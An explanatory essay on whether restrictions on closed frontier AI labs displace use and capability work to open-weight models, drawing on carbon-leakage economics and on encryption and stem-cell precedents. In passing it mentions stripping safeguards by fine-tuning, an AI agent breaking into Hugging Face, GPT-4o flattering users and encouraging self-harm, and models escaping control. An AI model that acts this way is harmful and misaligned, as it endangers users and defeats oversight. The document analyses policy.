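# Do restrictions on frontier AI labs push users and capability work to open-weight models?

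## Open-weight models, closed models and the kinds of restriction

Developers of large AI models release them in two main ways. A closed model stays on the developer's own computers, and users reach it through an app or through a programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude models are closed. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numerical values learned in training, as files that others can download, run and modify. Some critics of slowing or restricting the leading closed laboratories say that users, developers and technical progress would move to open-weight models, which nobody can monitor or recall, so the restriction would do considerable harm and prevent little. Judging that claim requires knowing what a developer gives away by publishing the weights, and which restrictions apply only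 to the closed laboratories.

### What weights are

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Software turns each token of the input into a list of numbers and multiplies those lists by the model's weights, or parameters, layer after layer, until it has a probability for every token that might come next. The weights start as random values. In training, the developer's computers process trillions of tokens of text and, after each wrong prediction, adjust the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Everything the model learns in training is stored in the weights. The surrounding software is comparatively short and much of it is public, so a person who has the weights effectively has the model.

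Anyone may download such files, but few people can run the largest of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has about 2.8 trillion weights, which fill about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Compressed to half a byte each, they still fill about 1.4 terabytes. That all but rules out running the model on a single consumer machine, according to ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

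Engineers measure training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb estimates the total by multiplying six by the number of weights used for each token and by the number of training tokens. Many large models now use only some of their weights for each token. K3.1 Pro, for example, uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion. Training a model of that shape on 30 trillion tokens (an invented figure) would take 6 × (1.04 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³), or about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Some laws attach duties to models whose training total exceeds a set level, called a compute threshold. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of a finished model by training it further on a comparatively small set of examples, such as a few thousand medical notes, and takes far less computation.

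### What a download allows

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, distinguishes seven levels of access to AI models. At the first level, outsiders cannot use the model at all, as with Google's Flamingo. The next three levels are access through an app, through an API, and through an API that also lets customers fine-tune the model. At the fifth level, the developer publishes the weights. At the seventh, the developer publishes the weights, training data and code without conditions.

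An API customer sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back. The developer can read or scan the requests, filter the answers, close accounts, and change or withdraw the model at short notice. Customers who fine-tune a model through an API, as OpenAI allowed with GPT-5, still do so on the developer's computers and do not get the weights.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without an account or a connection to the developer. A hospital can run the model on its own servers and keep patient records in the building. A start-up can fine-tune it for a language or a trade that the developer ignored, and a researcher can examine its inner workings. Users can also switch off any filters, train the model to stop refusing requests, and pass the altered copy on. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate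 the developer's loss of control with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model; outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier one. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, because existing copies would remain in use even if OpenAI stopped offering the file.

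Two kinds of business, model hubs and inference providers, stand between the developer and most users. A model hub is a site from which people download weights, and Hugging Face is the dominant one. DeepSeek's page there for its V4.1-Flash model has the files, the licence, a few lines of code that load the model, and links to inference providers for those who lack the hardware to run it. An inference provider runs models on its own machines, including models that others made, and sells access to them. Together AI and Fireworks specialise in this, and the cloud divisions of Amazon and Microsoft do it too. To the user, an inference provider is much like a closed developer's API, since it can see requests and close accounts. But many providers can offer the same model, so a customer whom one turns away can try another. Competition between them also pushes prices towards the cost of computing,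 as noted in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a paper from the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank that wants more American open releases.

### Why open-weight is not the same as open-source

Most of these models are not open-source, though news reports often call them that. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that places few restrictions on the user. The counterpart for an AI model would include the code and data that produced the weights, because the weights alone do not show how the developer made them or let anyone repeat the process. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition, the usual standard, and found that none supplied the information about training data that it requires. Mozilla also describes a fully open national model, which a Swiss public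 consortium trained on public supercomputers and released with its weights, data and training code.

Licences vary as well. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash under the standard MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Moonshot wrote its own licence for K3.1 Pro. Companies that sell the model as a service and take in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, and products with more than 100 million monthly users must display the model's name, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports that Amazon's licence for Ergo, an open-weight model released in December 2026, lets users modify and redistribute the model commercially within an acceptable-use policy. American developers attach conditions more often than Chinese developers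 do. The Manhattan Institute finds that 81% of Chinese releases above 20 billion parameters carry one of two permissive standard licences (MIT or Apache 2.0), against 29% of American releases. Such conditions bind identifiable companies with revenue but do little to restrict private users whom the developer cannot see.

### The main open-weight developers

Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. DeepSeek became known worldwide in January 2025 with its R1 model. DeepSeek (2026) announced its newest release, V4.1-Flash, in September, and a larger V4.1-Pro is still to come. Alibaba makes the Qwen family, which has more than 150,000 derivatives by other developers on Hugging Face. Moonshot AI makes Kimi, and Z.ai makes GLM, now at version 5.3. Europe's main entrant is the French company Mistral. It published the weights of Large 4 in the same week that Moonshot published those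 of K3.1 Pro, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. American releases have been less regular. Meta published its Llama models for years, Nvidia publishes the Nemotron series, and OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its first open weights since GPT-2 in 2019. Amazon joined them with Ergo on 1 December 2026.

As of early December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro is the leading open-weight model by benchmark scores. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks it first among open-weight models on an index that combines many tests. Amazon's Ergo ranks first among the American open-weight models, and Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher than both. Although Amazon had an interest in showing Ergo ahead, the figures it published at Ergo's launch (Amazon, 2026) give K3.1 Pro the best open-weight score on eight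 of nine public benchmarks. Ergo scores higher on Amazon's in-house tests, which outsiders cannot check. The ranking by use is different. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many models, DeepSeek's smaller and cheaper V4.1-Flash handled more text than any other model in the second week of November, according to OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*.

"Open-weight" describes a particular model, and any of these companies could keep its next one closed. In August Alibaba said it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, a first for its top "Max" line. Three months later, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*, it launched a preview of the successor, Qwen4-Max, by subscription only and did not say whether it would publish the weights.

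### Five kinds of frontier restriction

The frontier means the most capable models that exist at a given time. A frontier restriction is any rule, order or voluntary decision that limits the training, release or use of the most capable closed models. Five kinds occur in practice:

1. A government order against a particular model, such as the one behind the 2026 suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.
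2. A licensing or testing duty that applies to every developer above some line. Under the European Union's AI Act, for instance, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them for serious risks.
3. A company's own pause or withheld release, as when OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 from February to November 2019.
4. A block on users in some countries, such as OpenAI's decision in 2024 to cut off API traffic from China.
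5. A model's refusal of certain requests. In July 2026, after an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, safeguards on closed frontier models blocked the company's requests for help in analysing the attack, and its staff turned to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on their own servers.

Restrictions differ in how much they limit users' access. A suspension or a country block cuts off the whole model. After a refusal, the user needs a substitute only for the refused task and can still use the model for everything else. A testing requirement may only delay access.

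Before its weights are released, an open-weight model is technically as easy to restrict as a closed one, because it is still only on one company's machines. A government can forbid publication, a legislature can require the model to pass a test first, and the company can choose to wait. The model may even be available only through the company's own services for a short time. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* offered the model through the company's apps and API immediately and promised the weights by 4 November. Moonshot had opened the API on 23 October, so for twelve days it could still have filtered requests or withdrawn the model. A developer can also build limits into the weights themselves. Moonshot says that it removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training to make misuse harder, and that the released version solves 81% of the problems on its internal hacking test, against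 90.5% for a version without that restriction. Trained refusals are also released with the weights, although users can train them away. The practical difficulty before release is jurisdiction. A legislature in Washington or Brussels can set conditions for a company that does business there, but it cannot stop a company in Beijing from publishing weights in China.

After releasing a model's weights, a developer controls only its own service. In September 2026, DeepSeek gave API customers four days' notice that from 14 September it would send all requests for V4-Pro, its older flagship, to V4.1-Flash. Anyone with a copy of V4-Pro's weights could keep using it. A pause that a company declares after publication likewise affects only its own service. The same is true of a new testing duty, because a developer that finds a fault can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.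 Country blocks work worst, because a hub or an inference provider can turn away visitors from a given country, but a single copy that crosses the border is enough to supply everyone there.

A government order can still have some effect after a model's release if it targets someone other than the developer. Officials can tell a hub to delete the files, tell inference providers to stop running the model, or tell businesses not to use it. Bengio and colleagues judge that removal from the hosting sites is a significant barrier to many casual misusers, while a determined person can still find a copy that someone saved or uploaded elsewhere. Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's AI division, told CNBC that cloud customers fear new rules in the United States that would block Chinese models or make companies disclose that they use them, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter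 open AI model* (2026). Amazon was launching an American substitute at the time, so the remark also served to promote its product. Still, such a rule could work on large firms even if the files remained available, because these firms have auditors, contracts and reputations to protect.

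## The displacement argument, premise by premise

Critics of frontier restrictions build on the limits of jurisdiction: Washington has no power over what Moonshot publishes in Beijing. Their argument, spelled out in full, has five premises:

1. When a restriction removes a closed model or makes it less useful, users move to open-weight models.
2. Researchers, engineers and investors follow, so work on new capabilities moves too.
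3. Open-weight models are close behind the best closed models and would keep advancing if the closed frontier slowed.
4. The displaced activity is more dangerous on open-weight models than it was on closed ones.
5. The rules do not reach the developers of open-weight models.

They conclude that the restriction raises total risk.

Most people who make the argument mention only one or two of the premises. The first appears in Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*, where Haitham Mengad, who co-founded a music start-up, says he began to see open models as an alternative when he lost access to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic took offline in June 2026. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for rules on the most capable models, includes a version of the second premise, that such rules could be counterproductive if companies moved to countries with lighter ones. According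 to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, American laboratories and policymakers also fear that slowing down alone would give the lead to China, whose open-weight models are closing the gap. That fear depends on both halves of the third premise, but one could be true without the other, because a developer may stay close behind only while there is a leader to learn from.

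The fourth premise draws support from what people can do with weights. Casper and colleagues report that users have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that attackers may be able to find flaws in closed models by studying similar open ones unobserved. The fifth premise depends on what governments choose to do, so it could stop being true. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if governments consider models at the level of Anthropic's Mythos 5 risky, China will not want them to be open either.

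Showing that a restriction is futile takes fewer premises than showing that it increases risk. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a company that pauses while the others continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. A restriction with that result would be futile, but it would not increase risk. To show that risk increases, a critic must also show that the activity does more harm where it moves.

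### Displaced use and displaced capability work

A restriction can displace use (the requests people send to models) or capability work (the research and engineering that make the next model stronger), and evidence that one has moved does not show that the other has. When Hugging Face's staff turned to GLM-5.2 after the July break-in, use moved to an open-weight model, but no researcher changed jobs, and the developer earns little or nothing when someone downloads free weights. An engineer who leaves a paused lab for an open-weight developer moves capability work there even if no customers switch.

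The two premises are connected when users pay the model's developer. A company that moves from Anthropic's API to DeepSeek's helps fund DeepSeek's next model. But if the company downloads the weights or buys access from an American inference provider, DeepSeek may earn nothing. A rise in the use of open models is therefore direct evidence for the first premise but only weak evidence for the second.

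### Leakage in climate policy

Climate economists have long studied a similar problem. When the European Union charges factories for the carbon dioxide they emit, steel and cement cost more to make there, and production may move to countries without such a charge. Economists call the resulting rise in foreign emissions carbon leakage. The leakage rate is that rise as a percentage of the domestic cut. If European factories cut emissions by 100 tonnes and foreign emissions rise by 30 tonnes as a result, the leakage rate is 30%, and the policy still prevents 70 tonnes of emissions. For AI, the leakage rate is the share of the restricted activity that reappears on open-weight models because of the restriction.

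Estimates of carbon leakage vary widely. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed schemes in which firms trade permits to emit. Across 25 modelling studies, predicted leakage ranged from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. A negative rate means that emissions also fall abroad, for example because cleaner technology spreads. An earlier meta-analysis by Branger and Quirion put the typical range at 5% to 25%, with a mean of 14%.

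Chen and colleagues, by contrast, pooled studies of what happened after carbon-pricing schemes began. They found no statistically significant effect on international trade, although most of these studies cover years when European governments gave vulnerable industries free permits. They did find a significant effect on investment, with firms in France, Germany and China putting more of their new subsidiaries in places without a carbon price. If AI is similar, customers could stay with closed models while investors move their money, and counting requests would not reveal that shift.

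"Because of the restriction" is the hardest part of the definition to satisfy. Misch and Wingender (2021), in *Revisiting Carbon Leakage*, suggest that earlier researchers may have found little leakage because carbon prices had varied so little. They instead used energy prices, which vary much more, and compared 21 sectors in 38 countries, filtering out national booms and worldwide shifts in an industry. Their leakage rates differ by country and could be higher than earlier estimates. AI presents a similar difficulty because people were already turning to open-weight models as these got better and cheaper. Simply comparing use before and after a restriction would count that growth as leakage.

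The carbon percentages themselves do not apply to AI. Moving a steelworks takes years, whereas a developer who reaches models through a service such as OpenRouter can switch by changing a name in a line of code. But an open-weight model may be unable to do the task the user wanted the closed one for.

### The break-even condition for misuse

Leakage below 100% can still leave the world worse off if each displaced unit does more harm than before. *Carbon leakage prospects under Phase III of the EU ETS and beyond* allows for this by measuring output leakage (the production that moves) separately from carbon leakage (the emissions that move). If foreign steelworks are dirtier, carbon leakage exceeds output leakage.

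The same reasoning gives a condition for AI misuse. Suppose that a restriction removes D units of use from closed models, where a unit might be a thousand requests. Each unit did an average harm of h_c there, so the restriction removes D·h_c of harm. A share L of that use moves to open-weight models, where each unit does an average harm of h_o, which adds D·L·h_o. The net change in harm is

D·L·h_o − D·h_c = D(L·h_o − h_c).

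Because D is positive, harm rises only if L·h_o is greater than h_c, or equivalently if

L > h_c / h_o.

Say that use does three times as much harm on open-weight models as on closed ones. The break-even leakage rate is then one third. If the restriction removes 1,000 units that each did one point of harm, and 200 of them move, harm falls from 1,000 points to 600. If 500 move, it rises to 1,500. The result depends heavily on the ratio, as the table shows for a restriction from which a quarter of use leaks (an invented figure):

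| Harm per unit on open models, relative to closed | Break-even leakage rate | Change in harm if 25% of use moves |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100% | −75% |
| 2 times | 50% | −50% |
| 3 times | 33% | −25% |
| 5 times | 20% | +25% |
| 10 times | 10% | +150% |

The ratio can also be below one. Missing safeguards raise h_o, but lower capability reduces it because a weaker model helps an attacker less. For a task that only the best closed models can do, the restriction lowers harm even if every user switches. Leakage can exceed 100% if open models are so cheap that people who switch use them more than they used the closed ones.

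The overall leakage rate can mislead because the people who switch may not be typical users. Suppose that 990 of the 1,000 units are harmless and ten are attacks, each of which does one point of harm on a closed model and three on an open one. If 200 units move, overall leakage is 20%, below the break-even rate of one third. But if nine of the ten attacks are among those 200, harm rises from 10 points to 27. The condition therefore has to hold for each group of users separately, and the overall rate is a poor guide to what malicious users do.

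Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models the closely related choice of whether a laboratory should withhold a model that helps both attackers and defenders or publish its weights. Each group finds a substitute for the withheld model after a random delay. Commey's baseline assumes an average delay of 1.05 years for sophisticated attackers, who can steal weights or buy access through intermediaries, and 1.43 years for defenders. In that baseline, a sophisticated attacker has about a 61% chance of having a substitute after one year, and a defender about 50%, so withholding the model delays defenders more. Commey warns that publishing may still be worse, because opportunistic attackers, who would hardly ever find a substitute on their own, would gain almost the whole capability.

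Computing power and expertise also affect who can switch. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes so much of both that the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors. A fraudster with a laptop might have to use a small model or an inference provider that can close the account.

The condition also leaves out benefits. Use that does not move to open-weight models ends, and most of it was probably harmless or valuable. A restriction can therefore reduce harm but remove benefits that outweigh the reduction.

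### Dangers that depend on the most capable model

The break-even condition adds up the harm from many separate uses. That suits fraud or routine hacking, where twice as much misuse does roughly twice the damage. Other dangers depend on how capable the best existing model is. If a model can escape its developer's control, or help design a weapon that nobody could have designed without it, a single copy may be enough to cause the harm.

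Leakage of use is the wrong measure for these dangers. While closed models are ahead, a restriction that holds them back also holds back the most capable model in the world. New customers do not by themselves make an open-weight model more capable, so this holds even if every customer moves to one. The danger can also grow without any customer moving, if an open-weight developer overtakes a halted leader and takes fewer precautions. Whether it can overtake the leader depends on how far behind it is and how fast it advances alone. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives a calculation in which a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up.

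Rivals also do not necessarily speed up when one laboratory slows down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models laboratories that divide their resources between research, safety and serving customers. When every laboratory puts half its resources into research, the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If one cuts its research share to 0.06%, the others cut theirs to 35%, and the probability falls to 57%. Restricting one laboratory therefore reduces the risk in this model, but only by 27% as much as a rule covering every laboratory would. The percentages depend on the model's assumptions.

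### Gomes's evidence for displacement

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restricting access to AI models may displace risk instead of reducing it. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, is mainly concerned with limits on open-weight models. Many poorer countries cannot train their own models but can run smaller open ones on ordinary servers. Although he is not discussing restrictions on closed laboratories, he proposes the same mechanism, that demand moves to places where oversight is weaker.

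Gomes describes three scenarios. In the first, governments restrict access and offer no alternative, so demand moves to unauthorised tools, offshore providers and smuggled chips. In the second, they also offer an approved alternative, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud services. More users then stay where someone can audit them, but those who want to avoid oversight still leave. In the third, which he favours, weights circulate freely and the chips that run them enforce the rules. In the break-even condition, the second scenario lowers L and the third lowers h_o.

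The third scenario relies on a proposed chip design called FlexHEG, in which a tamper-proof enclosure holds a processor that checks how the chip is being used. Gomes suggests three initial rules:

- Training runs above a compute threshold would produce a cryptographically signed record.
- The most capable models would run only as registered copies, so that nobody could duplicate them without permission.
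- Chips would have to confirm their compliance at regular intervals or lose some of their functions.

An international body modelled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee the system. Gomes acknowledges that existing chips would run for years without these controls, and that governments could abuse the controls to watch or shut down legitimate work.

The proposal is also hard to reconcile with his own account of the danger. He cites research in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to undo a model's safety training. A training run that small would fall far below any threshold for signed records. And a model that can run only as registered copies is no longer open-weight, because people can't freely copy and run it.

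Gomes offers three main pieces of evidence that displacement already happens. The first is chip smuggling. By December 2025 the US Department of Justice had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months, despite American export controls. The controls clearly caused the smuggling, since without them the chips could have been shipped legally. But the case concerns hardware, and we can't calculate a leakage rate from it without knowing how many chips buyers would have imported if there were no controls.

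His second piece of evidence, the growth of open-weight models, concerns the right kind of model, but nothing links that growth to a restriction. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and free tools let people run compressed versions on their own computers. The growth came before the suspension of Claude Fable 5, and falling costs and better models would explain it just as well.

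The third is a survey by Gartner, a research company, of 302 cybersecurity leaders in the spring of 2025. Leaders at 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools that the employer had prohibited. The survey suggests that many workers ignore bans. It does not show that they turned to open-weight models, because "public tools" also covers closed services such as ChatGPT. It also does not show how much use the bans prevented, which would require a comparison with organisations without bans.

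The evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but it does not establish how much of the restricted activity moves to open-weight models, or whether enough moves to raise total harm. Gomes's formal claim is suitably modest. He accepts that limits on access can reduce real risks, particularly for extreme capabilities, and says only that displacement may offset this reduction if governments offer no alternative.

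### Three conclusions from the same premises

Even if all five premises are true, they show only that restricting only closed labs is a bad policy. They do not settle what should replace it, and people who accept roughly the same premises draw three different conclusions.

The first is not to restrict the technology. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* opposes a different measure, an American ban on Chinese open models, but it relies on the general principle that regulators and prosecutors should pursue what people do with AI and leave the software alone. This is attractive to anyone who thinks the risk from an unrestricted frontier is small, or that courts can deal with misuse afterwards. But under the fourth premise, open-weight models are more dangerous because nobody can see how people use them, so prosecutors would struggle to detect misuse too.

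Others conclude that the same rules should cover open and closed developers. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier". They accept that no laboratory is in a position to slow down alone, and Axios reports that they are asking Washington to back an international framework that could slow all of them. The climate research also suggests that wider coverage helps. In one modelling study that Chen and colleagues cite, leakage through lost competitiveness falls from 28% to 3% if China joins the European Union's effort.

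This second conclusion holds only if governments can change the situation the fifth premise describes. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which argues against giving up safety rules to stay ahead, calls the "wild west" of Chinese AI development largely a myth. *Who Can Say No?* notes that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other inspect their missile sites, but it also cites the view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a far-reaching global agreement is unlikely.

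The third conclusion is that governments should restrict hardware, because they can control the factories that make advanced chips but not files that anyone can copy. Some advocates want a moratorium on the production and sale of new AI chips for the data centres that train models. Governments could enforce it through the supply chain, since a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. Open and closed developers would face the same limit, whatever the law in their own countries. A moratorium would do serious harm outside AI, because weather forecasting, medical imaging and other scientific work use the same chips. It would do more to limit displaced capability work than displaced use, because it would slow the training of future models, but anyone who had already downloaded an open-weight model could keep running it on existing chips.

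## Two earlier cases: encryption exports and stem cell funding

Two older American policies restricted work that people in other countries could also do. In the 1990s the United States limited exports of strong encryption, and from 2001 to 2009 it withheld federal funding for research on newly created lines of human embryonic stem cells. Critics of both policies warned that the work would move abroad, and enough time has passed to check whether it did.

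### Encryption as a munition

Encryption software scrambles a message with a key, a string of binary digits (bits). An eavesdropper without the key can try every possible one, and each extra bit doubles the number to try. A computer that tests a billion keys a second could try every 40-bit key in about 18 minutes and every 56-bit key in a little over two years, but it would need about 10²² years for 128-bit keys.

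Until 1996 the State Department treated encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits as munitions under arms export law, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. The law did not limit domestic use, so software companies made a strong version for domestic customers and a weak one for export. In late 1996 the Clinton administration moved most of the controls to the Commerce Department. Companies could then export 56-bit products if they submitted a plan for adding key recovery, a feature that lets someone other than the user, such as the police, obtain the key.

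Congress had meanwhile asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study the policy. At the end of May 1996, the council published the findings of a committee led by Kenneth Dam, a former deputy secretary of state (IEEE, 1996). The committee concluded that widespread use of encryption was inevitable in the long run and, on balance, desirable. It recommended allowing exports of the government's own 56-bit cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), and relaxing the other controls gradually without abolishing them.

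Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, also challenged the rules in court. He wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and sued in 1995 after the State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. A federal district court held that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and a panel of appeal judges ruled for him in May 1999. The full appeal court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing, so the appeal set no binding precedent. Requiring a licence to publish model weights would raise a similar question, complicated by the fact that people cannot read weights as they can source code.

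Some U.S. senators based a bill, the PROTECT Act of 1999, on the displacement argument. One of them told a Senate hearing that it would let American companies export strong encryption whenever foreign products of the same strength existed. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill, but Congress took it no further, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

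The administration acted on its own in January 2000. Under the new policy, described in the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), companies submitted a product for review before selling it and reported their exports afterwards. The government could still refuse sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern. Anyone who published encryption source code openly only had to notify the government. The policy therefore loosened controls most for openly published source code, which officials had the least hope of containing.

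### The count of foreign encryption products

By 1999, critics of the export controls could cite a count of foreign encryption products. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) identified 805 hardware and software products with encryption from 35 countries outside the United States. An earlier survey had found 656 from 29 countries in December 1997. The researchers, from George Washington University and a security company, posted a call for information on mailing lists and searched the web and trade magazines. At least 167 of the products used ciphers with longer keys than DES. Britain made the most products (139), followed by Germany (104). Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that campaigned for looser controls, paid for part of the study.

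The count shows that a foreign customer could buy strong encryption without dealing with an American company. The security company's laboratory had also bought or downloaded many of the foreign products over the years and judged them comparable in quality to American ones on average.

These counts can't show that the export rules caused the growth in foreign products. The earlier survey had also found 963 American products, but Hoffman and colleagues did not update that figure and expected that it had risen too. If it had grown at the same rate, to about 1,180, the foreign share would not have changed. Online commerce was also expanding everywhere, and most of the new products protected email and network connections, for which engineers had just agreed new technical standards. Some of the additions may have been older products that the earlier survey missed. A list of products also doesn't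 measure how many people used them. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency, which Hoffman and colleagues summarise, found that American software still dominated world markets.

Company histories are better evidence of cause. Brokat, a German firm founded in 1994, broke into internet banking because it could offer German banks stronger encryption than the export versions of Netscape's and Microsoft's browsers. By 1998 it had half of the European market, according to a presidential advisory panel quoted by Hoffman and colleagues. Other foreign firms advertised their freedom from American rules. Cybernetica, in Estonia, promised long keys and no back doors, and Data Fellows, in Finland, told customers that its products were much more secure than export-restricted American ones. Some American companies, including Sun and RSA, bought foreign expertise and kept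 it abroad, where they could ship products under looser rules. The American rules clearly diverted some business, but these examples don't show how much.

Some foreign products, such as those from Brokat and the British-Irish firm Baltimore Technologies, were add-ons that let customers keep an American browser and added the strong encryption that its export version lacked. Those customers switched to a foreign product only for the function that the rules had weakened. Hugging Face did something similar in July 2026, when it used GLM-5.2 for analysis that closed models had refused to do. Such displacement would barely affect a company's total number of users.

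The weakened products did harm long after the rules had changed. Many web servers and browsers still supported export-grade encryption so they could communicate with old software. In 2015 researchers published two attacks that exploited this, FREAK and Logjam. An attacker who controlled part of the connection between a browser and a website could make them use the 512-bit public keys of the export era (a different kind of key, which needs to be much longer for the same security). Computers had become fast enough to break keys of that length, so the attacker could read or alter the traffic. FREAK relied on programming errors that made browsers accept weak keys they had not requested, while Logjam exploited a flaw in the protocol itself. Americans were exposed along with everyone else, although the government had never meant to weaken their encryption. The harm came from requiring a deliberately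 weak version of a product, and it would have occurred even if no customer had switched to a foreign supplier.

### Federal limits on stem cell funding

Embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, so researchers hoped to use them to repair damaged tissue. A University of Wisconsin laboratory first isolated human ones in 1998. The method destroyed embryos, and many Americans objected to paying for that with their taxes. On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush announced a compromise. Federal agencies would fund research on existing cell lines (populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory) but would not pay anyone to create or study new ones.

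Under the policy, scientists could still create and study any number of new lines with private or state money, provided they kept this work physically and organisationally separate from anything with federal support. In November 2004 California's voters approved Proposition 71, which authorised $3 billion in state bonds for stem cell research, mainly the kind that federal agencies would not fund, though lawsuits delayed the money.

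An early study, Owen-Smith and McCormick's 2006 letter *An International Gap in Human ES Cell Research*, found 132 articles published by the end of 2004 that reported using or creating human embryonic stem cells. From 2002 onwards, foreign teams published significantly more of them than American teams, which seemed to confirm that the United States was falling behind. But American institutions were still entering the field at much the same rate as foreign ones, and made up 21 of the 50 that published their first such article in 2004. American articles also appeared in more influential journals on average. The letter compares countries within a single field, so the gap might only reflect the worldwide spread of biomedical research.

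Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, dealt with that problem by comparing stem cell research with a second field. They counted the later articles that cited 16 founding articles on human embryonic stem cells, by year and country, and did the same for 51 founding articles on RNA interference (RNAi), a way of switching off genes. Both fields had grown from American breakthroughs in 1998 and had spread abroad at similar rates, but no special funding rule applied to RNAi. Any trend that affected American biology in general should therefore appear in both. Suppose, with invented figures, that American and foreign scientists each publish 200 articles on RNAi, while on stem cells the Americans publish 80 and the foreigners 200. If both fields had started out evenly split between the two groups, the American shortfall in stem cells is 60%.

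The actual shortfall was about that size at first. Relative to foreign output and the trend in RNAi, American stem cell output was 59% lower in 2002–03 and 29% lower in 2004–07, and by 2007 the difference was no longer statistically significant. Output had already fallen by about half in 2001. The August announcement can't explain much of that drop, because a project takes six months to a year to reach publication. Furman and colleagues think uncertainty after the 2000 presidential election may have discouraged researchers before there was a policy.

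The 25 leading research universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while other American institutions recovered only partly. Harvard opened a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. The number of articles Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but not afterwards. State money came too late to start the recovery, because the first state to pay out grants, New Jersey, did so only in December 2005.

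Other researchers disagree about the size of the lasting effect. *Identifying Under- and Overperforming Countries* (Levine, 2008) found that Americans had produced 36% of stem cell articles up to 2006, against 47% of those on RNAi. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) covered articles up to 2010 and found no significant overall effect, with Americans contributing to 34% of articles in each field. The extra years explain some of the difference, because they include most of the recovery. The method of counting probably explains some of it too. Levine assigned each article to the corresponding author's country, whereas Vakili and colleagues credited every author's country. Almost 30% of the American stem cell articles had foreign co-authors. Under the second method, if an American moved the restricted part of a project to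 a partner's laboratory in Israel, the article still counted fully as American.

The recovery may also have been temporary. DeRouen, McCormick and colleagues (2012) report in *The Race Is On* that American publication slowed relative to the rest of the world from 2008 to 2010 and fell in 2010.

Vakili and colleagues also compare limiting funding with limiting the research itself. They classed ten countries, including Germany, Italy and Japan, as constrained, typically because their laws banned research on human embryonic stem cells. Those countries produced 25% of articles on RNAi but only 11% of those on embryonic stem cells. Countries with flexible policies, such as Britain, Israel and Singapore, produced 37% of the RNAi articles and 54% of the stem cell articles. The United States, which restricted only federal funding, had the same share of both fields. Bans appear to have kept much more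 research out of a country than the funding limit did, and some of that research probably took place in countries with flexible policies instead.

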